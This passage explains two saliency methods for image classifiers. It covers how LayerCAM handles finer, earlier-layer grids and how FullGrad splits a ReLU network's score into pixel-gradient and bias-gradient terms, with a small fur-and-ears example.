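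LayerCAM can work at earlier layers with finer grids, such as the 56 by 56 cells of VGG-16's third block, because it keeps each cell's own slope where that slope is positive. In the earlier example of a channel that responds to fur on both animals, Grad-CAM averages the slopes and loses the channel, whereas LayerCAM would highlight only the cat. But the backward pass to an earlier layer is longer, so the slopes cross more ReLUs and max-poolings and pick up more of the noise that Grad-CAM avoids.

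FullGrad, a method by Srinivas and Fleuret, keeps the true gradient and accounts for the whole score. It uses the fact that the score of a ReLU network is exactly

y_c = Σ_i x_i · ∂y_c/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂y_c/∂b_j,

where the b's are the biases, counted separately at every cell. The first sum is the familiar product of pixels and slopes, and the second is the part that this product misses. A convolutional layer's bias terms have positions on its grid, so FullGrad can turn them into maps, enlarge them and add them to the pixel map. The sum is complete, but it doesn't always give the credit to the evidence. In the earlier example with fur and ears, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), both cues have a slope of zero when both are present. The formula then assigns the entire score of 1 to the constant at the front, which has no position in the picture.
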